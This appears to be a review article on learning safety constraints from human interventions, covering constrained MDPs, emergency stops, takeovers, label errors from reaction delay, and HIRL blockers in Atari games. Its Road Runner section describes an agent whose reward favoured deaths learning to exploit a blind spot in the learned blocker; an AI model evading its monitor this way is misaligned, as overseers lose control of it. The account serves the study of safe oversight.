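# Learning safety costs and constraints from human interventions

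## What an intervention reveals about an unwritten safety rule

Some methods in machine learning and robotics learn safety constraints from human interventions. A person supervises a system that is still learning and steps in when it is about to do something unacceptable. An algorithm then estimates an unwritten safety rule from when the person did and did not step in. Self-driving cars are a familiar example. Human drivers sit behind the wheel and take control when they expect the software to drive badly.

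The methods grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that an agent with no prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and received the bad result. This is acceptable in a video game but not near pedestrians, so someone has to block the agent's dangerous actions while it learns.

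### Rewards, costs and budgets

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the world is in some state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ gives a numerical reward for each step. The agent chooses actions according to its policy $\pi$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of all rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

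Nothing in that model prevents an agent from accepting harm in exchange for enough reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) therefore adds one or more cost functions $c_j(s,a)$, which measure harm or rule-breaking separately from reward, and a budget $\xi_j$ for each. In the form that Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, use, the problem is

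$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, c_j(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \xi_j \ \text{ for every } j.$$

The budget limits the average cost per run. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and everything else has a cost of 0. Without discounting, a budget of 0.01 allows an average of one crash per hundred runs, and only a budget of zero rules out crashes.

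One could instead subtract a large penalty from the reward, without using a constraint. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, for a failure the agent must never reach in a system without randomness, some finite penalty is always large enough to replace the constraint, and a larger one does no harm to the optimal solution. But a penalty can fail when the constraint is a cost budget. Lindner and colleagues show that when two experts pursue different rewards under the same constraints, there may be no single penalty that makes both experts' behaviour optimal. A rule that should carry over between tasks is therefore better kept as a constraint.

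### Rules that are easier to show than to write

The formula takes the costs and budgets as given, so someone has to supply them. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, argue that writing a cost function is difficult because the designer must anticipate every unsafe behaviour. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A person can be told this rule in one sentence, but the robot needs it as a function of camera images and joint angles, which is slow and error-prone to write by hand.

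Saunders and colleagues let the supervisor decide which actions are catastrophic, meaning unacceptable under any circumstances, even on the first day of training. She would tolerate a car that drives too slowly while it learns, for example, but not one that hits a pedestrian. She only has to recognise when a violation is coming, which is much easier than stating the rule.

A learner can also infer constraints from demonstrations of good behaviour. Kim and colleagues do this by forbidding rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen but did not. As they acknowledge, an expert also leaves most safe things undone, so the inferred constraint tends to forbid everything outside the demonstrations. Their remedy is to collect demonstrations of many different tasks. A supervised learner reaches situations an expert would never enter, and the supervisor's reaction there provides information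 that a demonstration cannot.

### Three ways to step in

The lightest intervention blocks one action. In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, the human sees the current state and the agent's proposed action before it takes effect. If she objects, she substitutes a safe action and the agent receives a penalty. The log records every state-action pair and whether she blocked it, so it identifies exactly which action she refused and in which state. This method requires the human's constant attention. In their experiments on Atari video games, a human watched every frame for the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down so that she could keep up. In a task that is inherently fast, the human has no time to block actions.

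An emergency stop ends the whole run. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, picture a large red button, which the supervisor presses when the agent leaves some set of states that she has in mind. They suggest that people find this more natural than correcting actions or giving scores, and that the signal may be less noisy as a result. But their own example shows how mixed the signal can be: the supervisor may press the button when a robot collides with furniture, and also when it strolls into a room that has nothing to do with its task. The second press is about wasted time. (Faster learning was their main aim, so for them this was no defect.)

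A stop also records little beyond the run up to the button press and the state in which it ended. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) write in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that the signal indicates that a behaviour should not continue but leaves open what the agent should do instead. It does not identify the earlier action that caused the trouble either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) accordingly classes emergency stops as supplementary feedback, which cannot support a reward model on its own. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes a similar limitation mathematically. If a stop is read as a preference for the shortened run over the same run completed, it constrains the reward only along that one trajectory, and comparisons between different trajectories leave strictly less ambiguity.

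In a takeover, the human drives for a while and then hands control back. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a supervisor who feels a rally car start to skid off the track, grabs the controls, recovers, and returns the wheel to the learner. Takeovers produce the richest log, which contains the learner's driving beforehand, the state in which the human stepped in, the human's actions during the recovery, and the state in which the human was willing to hand back control. The log still doesn't record why the human took over. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reports that people controlling robot arms tend to step in when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck in the task, and to hand back control once the arm is through. An arm that struggles at a narrow opening may be stuck without endangering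 anything.

### When the supervisor does nothing

In most time steps of any log, the supervisor does not intervene. A ten-minute drive might contain three takeovers and thousands of steps without one, and discarding those steps would waste information. Spencer and colleagues interpret them by assuming that the supervisor has a good-enough region in mind, a set of states and actions she is willing to tolerate. She leaves the robot alone while it stays inside this region, even if she would have acted differently herself, and takes over to steer it back as soon as it leaves. If she does behave this way, every step without a takeover shows that she found the robot's state and action acceptable.

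Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, also treat the lack of a stop as data, which they call "safe-feedback". Their model of the supervisor makes it possible to calculate how much that data is worth. Let $C$ be the discounted cost she expects if the agent carries on from its present state. The probability that she stops it is

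$$P(\text{stop}) = 1 - e^{-\alpha C},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means a more cautious supervisor. Take $\alpha = 1$ and compare a harmless state ($C = 0$) with a slightly dangerous one ($C = 0.1$). A stop has probability zero in the first and about 0.095 in the second, so under this model a single stop proves that some danger lies ahead. Silence has probability 1 in the first and about 0.905 in the second, which barely separates them. It would take thirty silent visits to the dangerous state to bring the probability of that record down to 0.05.

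The reasoning is shaky because it requires the thirty visits to be independent. If a supervisor looks away for thirty steps, all thirty silences have the same cause. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) starts from this situation, with one person dividing her attention among several robots. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) adds that the frequency of feedback varies greatly between people, and that a supervisor may leave before training ends. Even attentive supervisors may hold back. *MILE* (2025) mentions that some people wait for a robot to fail recoverably before they take control, and acknowledges that a person may wrongly predict what the robot will do next. The log doesn't record why a supervisor was silent, so approval and inattention look the same in it.

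Stops are also less reliable than the formula implies, because people sometimes intervene when there is no danger. Poletti and colleagues checked their model against 100 volunteers, who watched recorded episodes and marked when they would have stopped the agent. In three of the four episodes they plot, the median human stop was close to the model's for at least one of the discount factors they tried. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the model, because the discount factor that matched could differ from one episode to the next.

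### A car, a wall and three boundaries

It is easy to confuse the distance at which a supervisor decides to intervene, the distance at which the takeover begins, and the distance the car needs to stop. Suppose a car drives at 2 m/s straight towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 1 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, $2^2/(2 \times 1) = 2$ m. The supervisor decides to intervene when the car is 4 m from the wall. She needs half a second to reach the brake, during which the car travels 1 m, so the takeover begins at 3 m. She brakes fully, and the car stops 1 m from the wall.

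| Distance from the wall | What happens there | Marked in the log? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | The supervisor decides to act | No |
| 3 m | The takeover begins | Yes |
| 2 m | Last point at which full braking is enough | No |
| 0 m | The car touches the wall: failure | No |

Her 4 m is a sensible figure because it allows 2 m for braking, 1 m for her reaction and 1 m to spare. *V2V communication-based rail collision avoidance system for urban light rail vehicles* (2020) uses the same arithmetic to warn a tram driver once the gap ahead shrinks to the sum of the braking distance, the distance covered during the reaction time and one further distance term.

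Failure here means touching the wall, but it can become unavoidable before the car gets there, as it does for a car 1.5 m away at 2 m/s. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. They call the forbidden states the failure set, and use "safe set" only for states from which some way of acting avoids failure for all future time. The car needs 0.5 m to stop at 1 m/s and 4.5 m at 3 m/s, so the boundary of the safe set is a curve in distance and speed.

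The supervisor's own boundary is a third one. McPherson and colleagues model her as judging safety from a mental picture of how the robot moves, possibly a wrong one, and adding some margin. They assume that she errs on the side of caution, so the region she treats as safe always lies inside the true safe set. The log records her boundary, shifted by her reaction delay, and neither of the other two. An entry at 3 m is equally consistent with a careful supervisor in a car with good brakes and a daring one in a car that can brake at only 0.67 m/s² and needs all 3 m to stop. Her recovery narrows this down a little, since the car stopped within 2 m and the point of no return therefore cannot be further out than that. An emergency stop that resets the run would not provide this bound.

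The assumption that she is cautious can be wrong. Suppose she overrates the brakes, decides to intervene at 2.5 m and takes over at 1.5 m. The car then hits the wall at 1 m/s. Her takeover began too late to prevent the crash, but its log entry has the same form as the one for the takeover at 3 m. An unnecessary takeover is harder to detect. If the learner would have braked by itself at 2.5 m, the takeover at 3 m was a false alarm, but the log can't show this because she took over before the learner had the chance to brake.

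Failure can become unavoidable before it happens, which also limits what blocking can do. At 1 m from the wall, no safe action is left to substitute. Saunders and colleagues distinguish catastrophes that a last-moment correction can prevent from those caused by a much earlier error, such as losing a point in the game Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the loss. They tested their scheme only on the first kind.

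An intervention can become unavoidable before it happens. Suppose the supervisor intervenes whenever a car is still moving at 4 m. A car travelling at 2 m/s must then start braking by 6 m to avoid an intervention. If it holds its speed until 5 m, the supervisor has not yet intervened, but the car can no longer stop in time. In the theory of Pronovost and colleagues, an action that provokes no immediate intervention may therefore still have to be ruled out if every path from it leads to an intervention later.

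### Six things to fit to the log

Researchers have turned such logs into six kinds of object. A classifier predicts whether the supervisor would step in, given a state and an action. A bounded value function gives each state-action pair a score, trained to fall on one side of a threshold where she stayed out and on the other side where she acted. A cost assigns a number to each step, and a CMDP keeps the total within a budget. A safe set is a region with a boundary, here a curve in distance and speed. A safety filter monitors the running system and replaces or alters actions classified as unsafe. A safety critic estimates the chance that an action leads to a bad event later on. The classifier, the value function and the cost grade the present step, while the safe set and the critic concern what can still happen after it. The filter acts on such an assessment while the car is moving.

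## Turning intervention records into training labels

All six need labelled examples, but a raw log shows only what happened at each step and who was in control. The simplest method is to label a step 1 if the supervisor took over and 0 if she left the agent alone. The 1s are correct if she takes over only when the agent's action is unacceptable, and the 0s are correct if she takes over whenever it is, but people who supervise real machines break both assumptions.

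### Comparing two actions

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on. In the simplest model of the supervisor, she steps in when

$$Q(s,a_h) - Q(s,a_r) > \delta,$$

where $a_h$ is the action she would take, $a_r$ is the agent's action, and $\delta$ is the shortfall she tolerates. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, trace this kind of rule to RLIF, an earlier method that gives the agent a negative reward where an intervention occurs and zero everywhere else. If the rule holds, a 1 means that the agent's action fell short by more than $\delta$, and a 0 means that it did not.

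The rule presumes that she knows what the agent is about to do. A robot can't check every movement with her first, so *MILE* has her compare her preferred action with a mental model $\hat\pi$, her own idea of how the robot will act:

$$P(\text{intervene}\mid s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a\mid s)\;\Phi\Big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q(s,a')\big] - c\Big).$$

Here $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ is the probability that she would choose action $a$, and $c$ is the effort of stepping in. The standard normal cumulative distribution function, $\Phi$, converts the difference into a probability. Suppose a robot arm is moving fast towards a glass jar and $c$ is 1. If she has one clearly preferred action, worth 3 more than what she expects the arm to do, she intervenes with probability $\Phi(3-1) \approx 0.98$. For a plastic jar the gap might be only 1, which gives $\Phi(0) = 0.5$. If she expects the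 arm to do what she would do, the gap is 0 and the probability is $\Phi(-1) \approx 0.16$.

Neither $\pi_h$ nor $\hat\pi$ is known, so the method fits a neural network to each. It assumes that the human picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Differences in $Q$ between actions in the same state then equal differences in log-probability, so the method needs no reward function. One part of the training loss compares the robot's new policy with the human's actions during takeovers. The other compares the predicted probability of an intervention with whether the human intervened, at every step, including those without an intervention.

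That second part lets the method learn when the human doesn't intervene. In those states, training lowers the predicted probability of an intervention by moving the policy and the mental model closer together. For continuous actions such as steering, this loss does not include the action the robot took. The method therefore treats the lack of intervention as approval of what the human expected the robot to do, and learns nothing from it about whether an unexpected action was acceptable.

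In a test of the model, ten people supervised a robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. They intervened about 30–40% of the time, and the model predicted when they would do so better than a plain neural-network classifier or a rule that always predicts no intervention. Part of this result came from the constants, however. For this task $c$ was 70 and the normal distribution had a standard deviation of 100, so the model gives a supervisor about a 24% chance of intervening even where she expects the robot to do exactly what she would. The paper's simulations don't test whether the model fits human behaviour, because they used the same formula to generate the interventions. The model also assumes that the supervisor's idea of the robot's policy is accurate, and that only the current state affects when she intervenes.

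### Progress over several steps

Teegavarapu and colleagues found evidence against the last of those assumptions when they examined real interventions. Eight people familiar with operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks, producing 24 runs and about 200,000 time steps. For each task, the team also trained a near-optimal reference policy, which supplied $V^*(s)$, the best return obtainable from state $s$. The only reward was for finishing, so $V^*$ is high when the arm is a few good steps from success and low when far away.

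If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's actions at takeovers should have scored worse than its other actions. They scored almost the same. The difference lay in the preceding steps, where $V^*$ had levelled off or dropped. The team therefore modelled an intervention as likely when

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < \delta,$$

and less likely otherwise. The best fit had $k = 9$ and $\delta = -0.158$. Because that threshold is negative, the fitted model responds to lost ground, which is a stronger condition than the stalled progress that the paper emphasises.

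| Predictor of interventions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Progress over the last nine steps | 0.175 | 0.606 |
| Shortfall of the current action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |

Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that were predicted. The random predictor's precision shows that people intervened in about 8% of the test samples. Predicting from recent progress doubles that precision, but five out of six of the predicted interventions still don't happen, so it explains poorly why people intervene.

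The study design may also have favoured progress as an explanation for interventions. The paper describes participants as intervening when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making insufficient progress. If they were told to do this, the finding partly reflects their instructions. The tasks also involved no danger, whereas someone supervising a robot near pedestrians may well react to a single action. Still, the finding is consistent with *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), in which several features of a robot's motion together predicted the timing of corrections better than one measure of optimality did.

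The action at the moment of takeover may therefore be good, and the mistake may lie several steps earlier, in rows that the simple scheme marks as safe. Rows recorded while the human is driving are also unreliable. In the Q-OIL data, 30% of the human-controlled segments ended further from the goal than they began.

### Five steps on the wrong side

Reaction time adds a more predictable error. In the car example, half a second passes between the supervisor's decision at 4 m and her takeover at 3 m. The log records ten steps a second, so the car covers 0.2 m per step. The simple scheme labels as safe all five steps from her decision until her takeover, at 4.0, 3.8, 3.6, 3.4 and 3.2 m.

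A classifier trained on many such approaches would place the boundary at 3 m. That is harmless if the classifier applies the brakes itself, since the car needs only 2 m to stop. If it instead warns a human who takes another half second to brake, braking starts at 2 m and the car stops just as it reaches the wall.

Moving every label back by five steps would repair this log, but only because the delay is known and constant. Real delays vary and are unknown. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Novices stepped in earlier than intermediate and experienced users. One intermediate participant described waiting 10–20 seconds because the robot sometimes frees itself. At ten steps a second, that wait would mislabel 100 to 200 steps. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via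 Correction Timing*, many participants waited until the end of the task to make their corrections.

Supervisors sometimes delay intervention deliberately. Under the protocol in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), they leave the robot alone after a severe deviation and let it explore until time runs out. They intervene earlier only once the same deviation has occurred twice in the same place. Labelling the steps without intervention as approved would therefore teach the robot to repeat severe deviations.

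### Asking the supervisor how late she was

A late takeover shows how to escape a bad situation but not how to avoid it. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid, with a program as the supervisor. They trained the humanoid with HG-DAgger, a standard method that imitates the supervisor's actions during takeovers, on equally large datasets with different delays. Average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones.

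Learning from Delayed Interventions assumes that the supervisor assigns a cost to each state and action, adds up the costs over a recent window (30 steps, for example), and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. A distracted supervisor has a higher $\alpha$. People can't state such a number precisely, so after a takeover the supervisor gives a grade from 1 to 4. A 1 means she reacted to a minor mistake, a 2 to a serious one, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps, and a 3 to a state that would have ended the run immediately. A 4 means she took over too late.

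The algorithm then compares segments of the log. Suppose segment A ended in a takeover at threshold $\alpha_A$, and segment B passed without one at threshold $\alpha_B$. If $\alpha_A \ge \alpha_B$, A must have cost more, because its total exceeded $\alpha_A$ while B's did not exceed $\alpha_B$. If $\alpha_A < \alpha_B$, the comparison doesn't show which cost more, because B may have been worse and the supervisor may have tolerated it. The method therefore gives less weight to the absence of a takeover when the supervisor is inattentive.

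A learned cost function $c(s,a)$ has to reproduce these comparisons. With $C_A$ and $C_B$ as the summed costs of the two segments, the model sets

$$P(\text{A costs more than B}) = \frac{e^{C_A}}{e^{C_A}+e^{C_B}}$$

and training adjusts $c$ until the probabilities fit. No individual step needs a label. In the car example, the stretch from 6 m to 4 m also occurs in runs that pass without a takeover, so it should end up cheap, while full speed at 3.4 m should end up expensive.

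Comparisons alone did not constrain the cost function enough, so the team added random noise to the supervisor's actions and trained the cost to equal the size of the noise. Finally, they trained the policy to imitate the supervisor where she drove and to keep the learned cost low everywhere.

Human supervisors provided the interventions in three simulated driving tasks. The table gives the share of test runs that ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

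| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Expert Intervention Learning marks a fixed window of steps before each takeover as bad. When delays are long, the window has to be long too, so it includes many harmless steps. Zhu and colleagues found that marking every step in a 30-step window as bad worked poorly, so they labelled only the steps outside the window, marking them as good.

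The highway gain is large, but it came from the task with the most interventions, over 2,200. At the intersection, the advantage is about the size of the spread between runs. The results also depend on honest grades. When the team replaced the supervisor's grades with the delay they had asked her to aim for, early endings on the highway rose from 0.34 to 0.58, still better than the rival methods. Without the noise term, they rose to 0.99.

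The method sets the cost to zero whenever the human is driving, which is doubtful because danger often peaks after a takeover. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 2,031 cases in which a driver-assistance system switched off while the car was closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. A cost of zero is a fair label for the driver's action, since braking was presumably right, but it is badly wrong as a label for the state.

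### Ranking moments by their order

Grading takes effort from the supervisor, and old logs don't include grades. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use only the order of events. They split each record at the intervention into the motion before it, the motion the robot had planned next, and the human's correction. They then use these parts to build pairs of moments in which one should have a higher value than the other.

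The training labels rank the human's correction above the plan it replaced, either as a whole or at 30 matched points. Two hypotheses were tested for the period before the intervention. Under the first, the human judges the robot's behaviour to be getting steadily worse, so $V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1})$ for each pair of neighbouring steps up to the takeover. Under the second, value rises to a peak and then drops. The log doesn't record when the peak occurred, so the algorithm alternates between estimating its position and refitting the values.

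In the car example, the first hypothesis ranks 4.0 m above 3.8 m, 3.8 m above 3.6 m, and so on. The five late steps are no longer labeled "safe", and the algorithm doesn't need to estimate her reaction time. But this hypothesis also ranks 20 m above 19.8 m, where nothing was wrong. The second hypothesis was meant to avoid this kind of error.

The simpler hypothesis, steady decline, nevertheless better predicted when people would correct the robot. The data were 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm in pick-and-place trials. In the runs used to choose settings, values learned from steady decline gave an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 for the peak model and 1.18 for the matched points after the takeover. Values learned from the matched points were best for inferring the person's goal. Combining steady decline with the matched points worked well for both tasks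 and beat a version of MILE adapted to learn values. The combination did about as well on people who were not in the training data.

Shuffling the order of the learned values made forecasts worse for five of the six models, which supports the Q-OIL finding that recent history matters. The method is less proven as a solution to delay. An error of 0.94 seconds is about nine steps, longer than the delay in the car example. Every record contained a correction, so the models forecast only when a person will step in, not whether. The team also excluded the latest interventions, those made in the last tenth of the planned motion. Training used the true goal of each trial, which an ordinary driving log would not contain.

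### Danger, slowness, style and distrust

Even a perfectly timed label doesn't show why the person intervened. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), seventeen drivers used a Porsche speed-control system on their commutes and recorded a spoken reason after each intervention, 3,335 in all. The most common kind of reason was personal preference, meaning that the system was working as designed but the driver wanted something else. The others were situations the system was not built for, such as red lights, and wrong map or sensor data. In one example, the car slowed for a bend and the driver pressed the accelerator. Labeling that intervention as a safety correction would mark the cautious speed as dangerous.

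Larger datasets are just as mixed. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers, and 60% of them coincided with a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light or sign. The team had to review video manually to sort the takeovers, and when it relabelled 325 clips blind, the new labels matched the original ones for only 79%. Even after sorting, the signals do not show what prompted each takeover.

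People's trust in the robot also distorts the record, in a less obvious way. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that would succeed, if left alone, in either 25% or 75% of trials. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the poor robot and gave more unnecessary ones to the good one. Wang and colleagues had expected people to distrust the poor robot and correct it needlessly. The same movement can therefore get a different label depending on what the robot did earlier, and the meaning of the labels may drift as a learner improves.

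A safety label that mixes interventions made for different reasons turns preferences into prohibitions. Slowness should be traded off against other goals, and a commuter's preference about bends should not constrain an ambulance. The grades in Learning from Delayed Interventions have this problem, since a 2 can mean a substantial slowdown, a missed opportunity or an approaching crash.

When a log mixes takeovers made for different reasons, it can also hide a classifier's failure to detect danger. Suppose 10 of 100 takeovers were responses to danger and the rest to slowness or style. A classifier that detects all of the other 90 and none of those 10 has a recall of 90%, and no test against the log would reveal that it had learned nothing about safety. To detect this failure, someone has to record the reason for at least a sample of takeovers. Saunders and colleagues reduced the problem by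 having their supervisor object only to catastrophic actions.

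## Classifiers that imitate a human blocker

If a supervisor sees every action before it takes effect and blocks only catastrophic ones, the log of her decisions needs little correction. The simplest model to fit to such a log is a classifier that predicts which actions she would block. Saunders and colleagues called their version of this approach Human Intervention RL (HIRL). They wanted the classifier, or blocker, to replace the human completely, because nobody can watch an agent for the 100 million time steps that its training may take.

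### How HIRL trains a blocker

In HIRL, the human first blocks a new agent's catastrophic actions in a slowed-down game. Each logged state-action pair has a label, 1 if she blocked the action and 0 if she did not. The game then pauses while a neural network, the blocker, learns to predict the labels. Once the blocker does well on labelled examples held back from its training, it replaces the human and the game resumes at full speed. The blocker then checks every action for as long as the agent runs.

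The network was a small convolutional network, a type suited to images. It took a 105-by-80-pixel colour image of the screen and the agent's proposed action as input, and produced a score between 0 and 1. For Pong, it had two convolutional layers of four filters each, followed by two layers of ten units.

The blocker stops any action whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed dangers but causes more false alarms. Suppose the score is an accurate probability $p$ of catastrophe, and a missed danger is $k$ times as bad as a false alarm. Blocking is then worthwhile when $pk > 1-p$, which means $p > 1/(k+1)$. For $k = 999$, the threshold is 0.001.

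The scores may not be accurate probabilities. For two of their three games, Saunders and colleagues gave the blocked and unblocked examples equal total weight in training, so that the network would also learn from the rarer kind. With this reweighting, if one pair in a hundred is catastrophic, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of only 1%. The team chose its thresholds by trial instead. One can start with a very low threshold, which blocks far too much, and raise it until the agent can learn the game.

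A blocker also needs a replacement for the action it stops. It could learn this from the human's own substitutions, but the team used simpler rules. In Pong the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders the blocker kept the agent's movement and removed the shot. In Road Runner the agent received its penalty and had to choose again, and the action with the lowest score always stayed available so that the agent could not run out of options. The Road Runner rule assumes that at least one action is safe. If a car is 1 m from a wall at 2 m/s and every action leads to a crash, the rule would still allow the action with the lowest score.

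*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) describes an alternative by Hilleli and El-Yaniv, in which a classifier trained through human interaction detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy learned from human demonstrations.

Without the penalty, the agent would have no reason to stop proposing bad actions, because the blocker would replace each one with a good action.

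### Results in three Atari games

Deaths in a video game do no real harm, so the team chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophic. Two of the authors acted as the human blocker for 4.5 hours of play, and the classifier then took over for another 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result under HIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
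| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Agents without oversight had more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The team also trained agents that the human blocked at first and then only penalized. These had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate never seemed to approach zero. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so no reward gained through a catastrophe could outweigh it. The HIRL agents also scored better at the games.

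Pong was easy to learn from because its catastrophe depends on little more than the paddle's height. About 120 labelled catastrophes among roughly 20,000 observations were enough. They came quickly because a new agent attempts a catastrophe about every 166 observations. A trained agent attempts one about every 100,000 observations, so the human time HIRL needs grows steeply when catastrophes are rare.

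In Space Invaders, the agent starts each game at the left of the screen. After the human had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed in the far left corner, where it had learned that it would not be penalized. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the log contained no examples of shooting them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for such examples would take 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right instead. The perfect result in this game therefore depended on people noticing a gap in the data that the blocking had caused.

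### The blind spot in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the agent controls a cartoon bird that eats seed and runs away from a coyote. Learning agents tend to discover that the bird repeats part of Level 1 if it dies at the right moment. They can earn more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The reward therefore favoured the deaths that the blocker was supposed to prevent.

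An early version of the blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare apart from a few spikes. After 16 million frames, the agent found another form. It ran along the top of the screen into the right-hand corner and let the coyote catch it there. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues presume the blocker failed because the bird looks different at the top of the screen than anywhere else. Agents had found other blind spots in an even earlier version.

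The agent explored partly at random, and any death the blocker missed earned points, so training made that death more likely. The agent did not need to represent the blocker or plan around it. Training can thus turn a blind spot that random play would hit once in a million frames into the agent's regular route. Testing the blocker on held-out examples from the human's session gives little warning, because the agent that produced those examples had not yet discovered the blind spot.

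The team then looked for mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting labels, and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Because the data contained so few catastrophes, a handful of wrong labels had evidently made the blocker much worse. The retrained blocker was still far from the goal of no catastrophes, since a run of 16 million frames at the new rate would include about 1,600 deaths.

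### Other agents, and an agent that forgets

A blocker's decision depends only on the screen and the proposed action, so the same blocker can be used with different agents. In Pong, the team took a blocker trained with one agent and applied it to agents with other network designs and settings, to one that used a different learning algorithm, and to one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It blocked every catastrophe, and all of the agents still mastered the game.

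The agent trained to seek catastrophes had few options in Pong, because a paddle can enter the bottom of the screen in only one way and the blocker had seen many examples of it. Road Runner was a harder test because there are many ways to die, and even an ordinary agent defeated the blocker.

In Pong, the agent still needed the blocker after penalties had trained it to avoid catastrophes, as it attempted one about every 80 episodes. It could have done so because it picks its actions partly at random, or because it kept forgetting what it had learned. To find out which, the team switched off the randomness, the learning, or both.

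| Agent | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|
| Random choice, still learning | 0.012 |
| No randomness, still learning | 0.079 |
| Random choice, learning off | 0.003 |
| No randomness, learning off | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help but stopping the learning did, which suggests catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network forgets what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. An agent that has stopped attempting catastrophes no longer receives the penalties that taught it to avoid them. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. A frozen agent without randomness attempted no catastrophes, but it also could not improve, so an agent that keeps learning needs its blocker permanently.

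### Training data from an agent that plans

A blocker learns from the actions the agent tries, so a different agent might supply better examples. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an agent that learns a model of its environment, a network that predicts the next state and reward. The agent generates many random sequences of actions, uses the model to predict the outcome of each, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. A human blocks the agent's unsafe actions for up to 1,000 steps, and then a blocker trained on the human's decisions takes over.

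In one of the two test environments, the agent has to cross a small island without stepping into the water. The team compared a blocker trained on data from the planning agent with one trained on data from a model-free agent, which learns by trial and error without a model of the environment.

| Labelled steps | Planning agent: accuracy | Precision | Recall | Model-free agent: accuracy | Precision | Recall |
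|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 69% | 100% | 57% | 53% | 98% |
| 750 | 85% | 80% | 92% | 55% | 52% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 81% | 100% | 78% | 70% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 78% | 100% |

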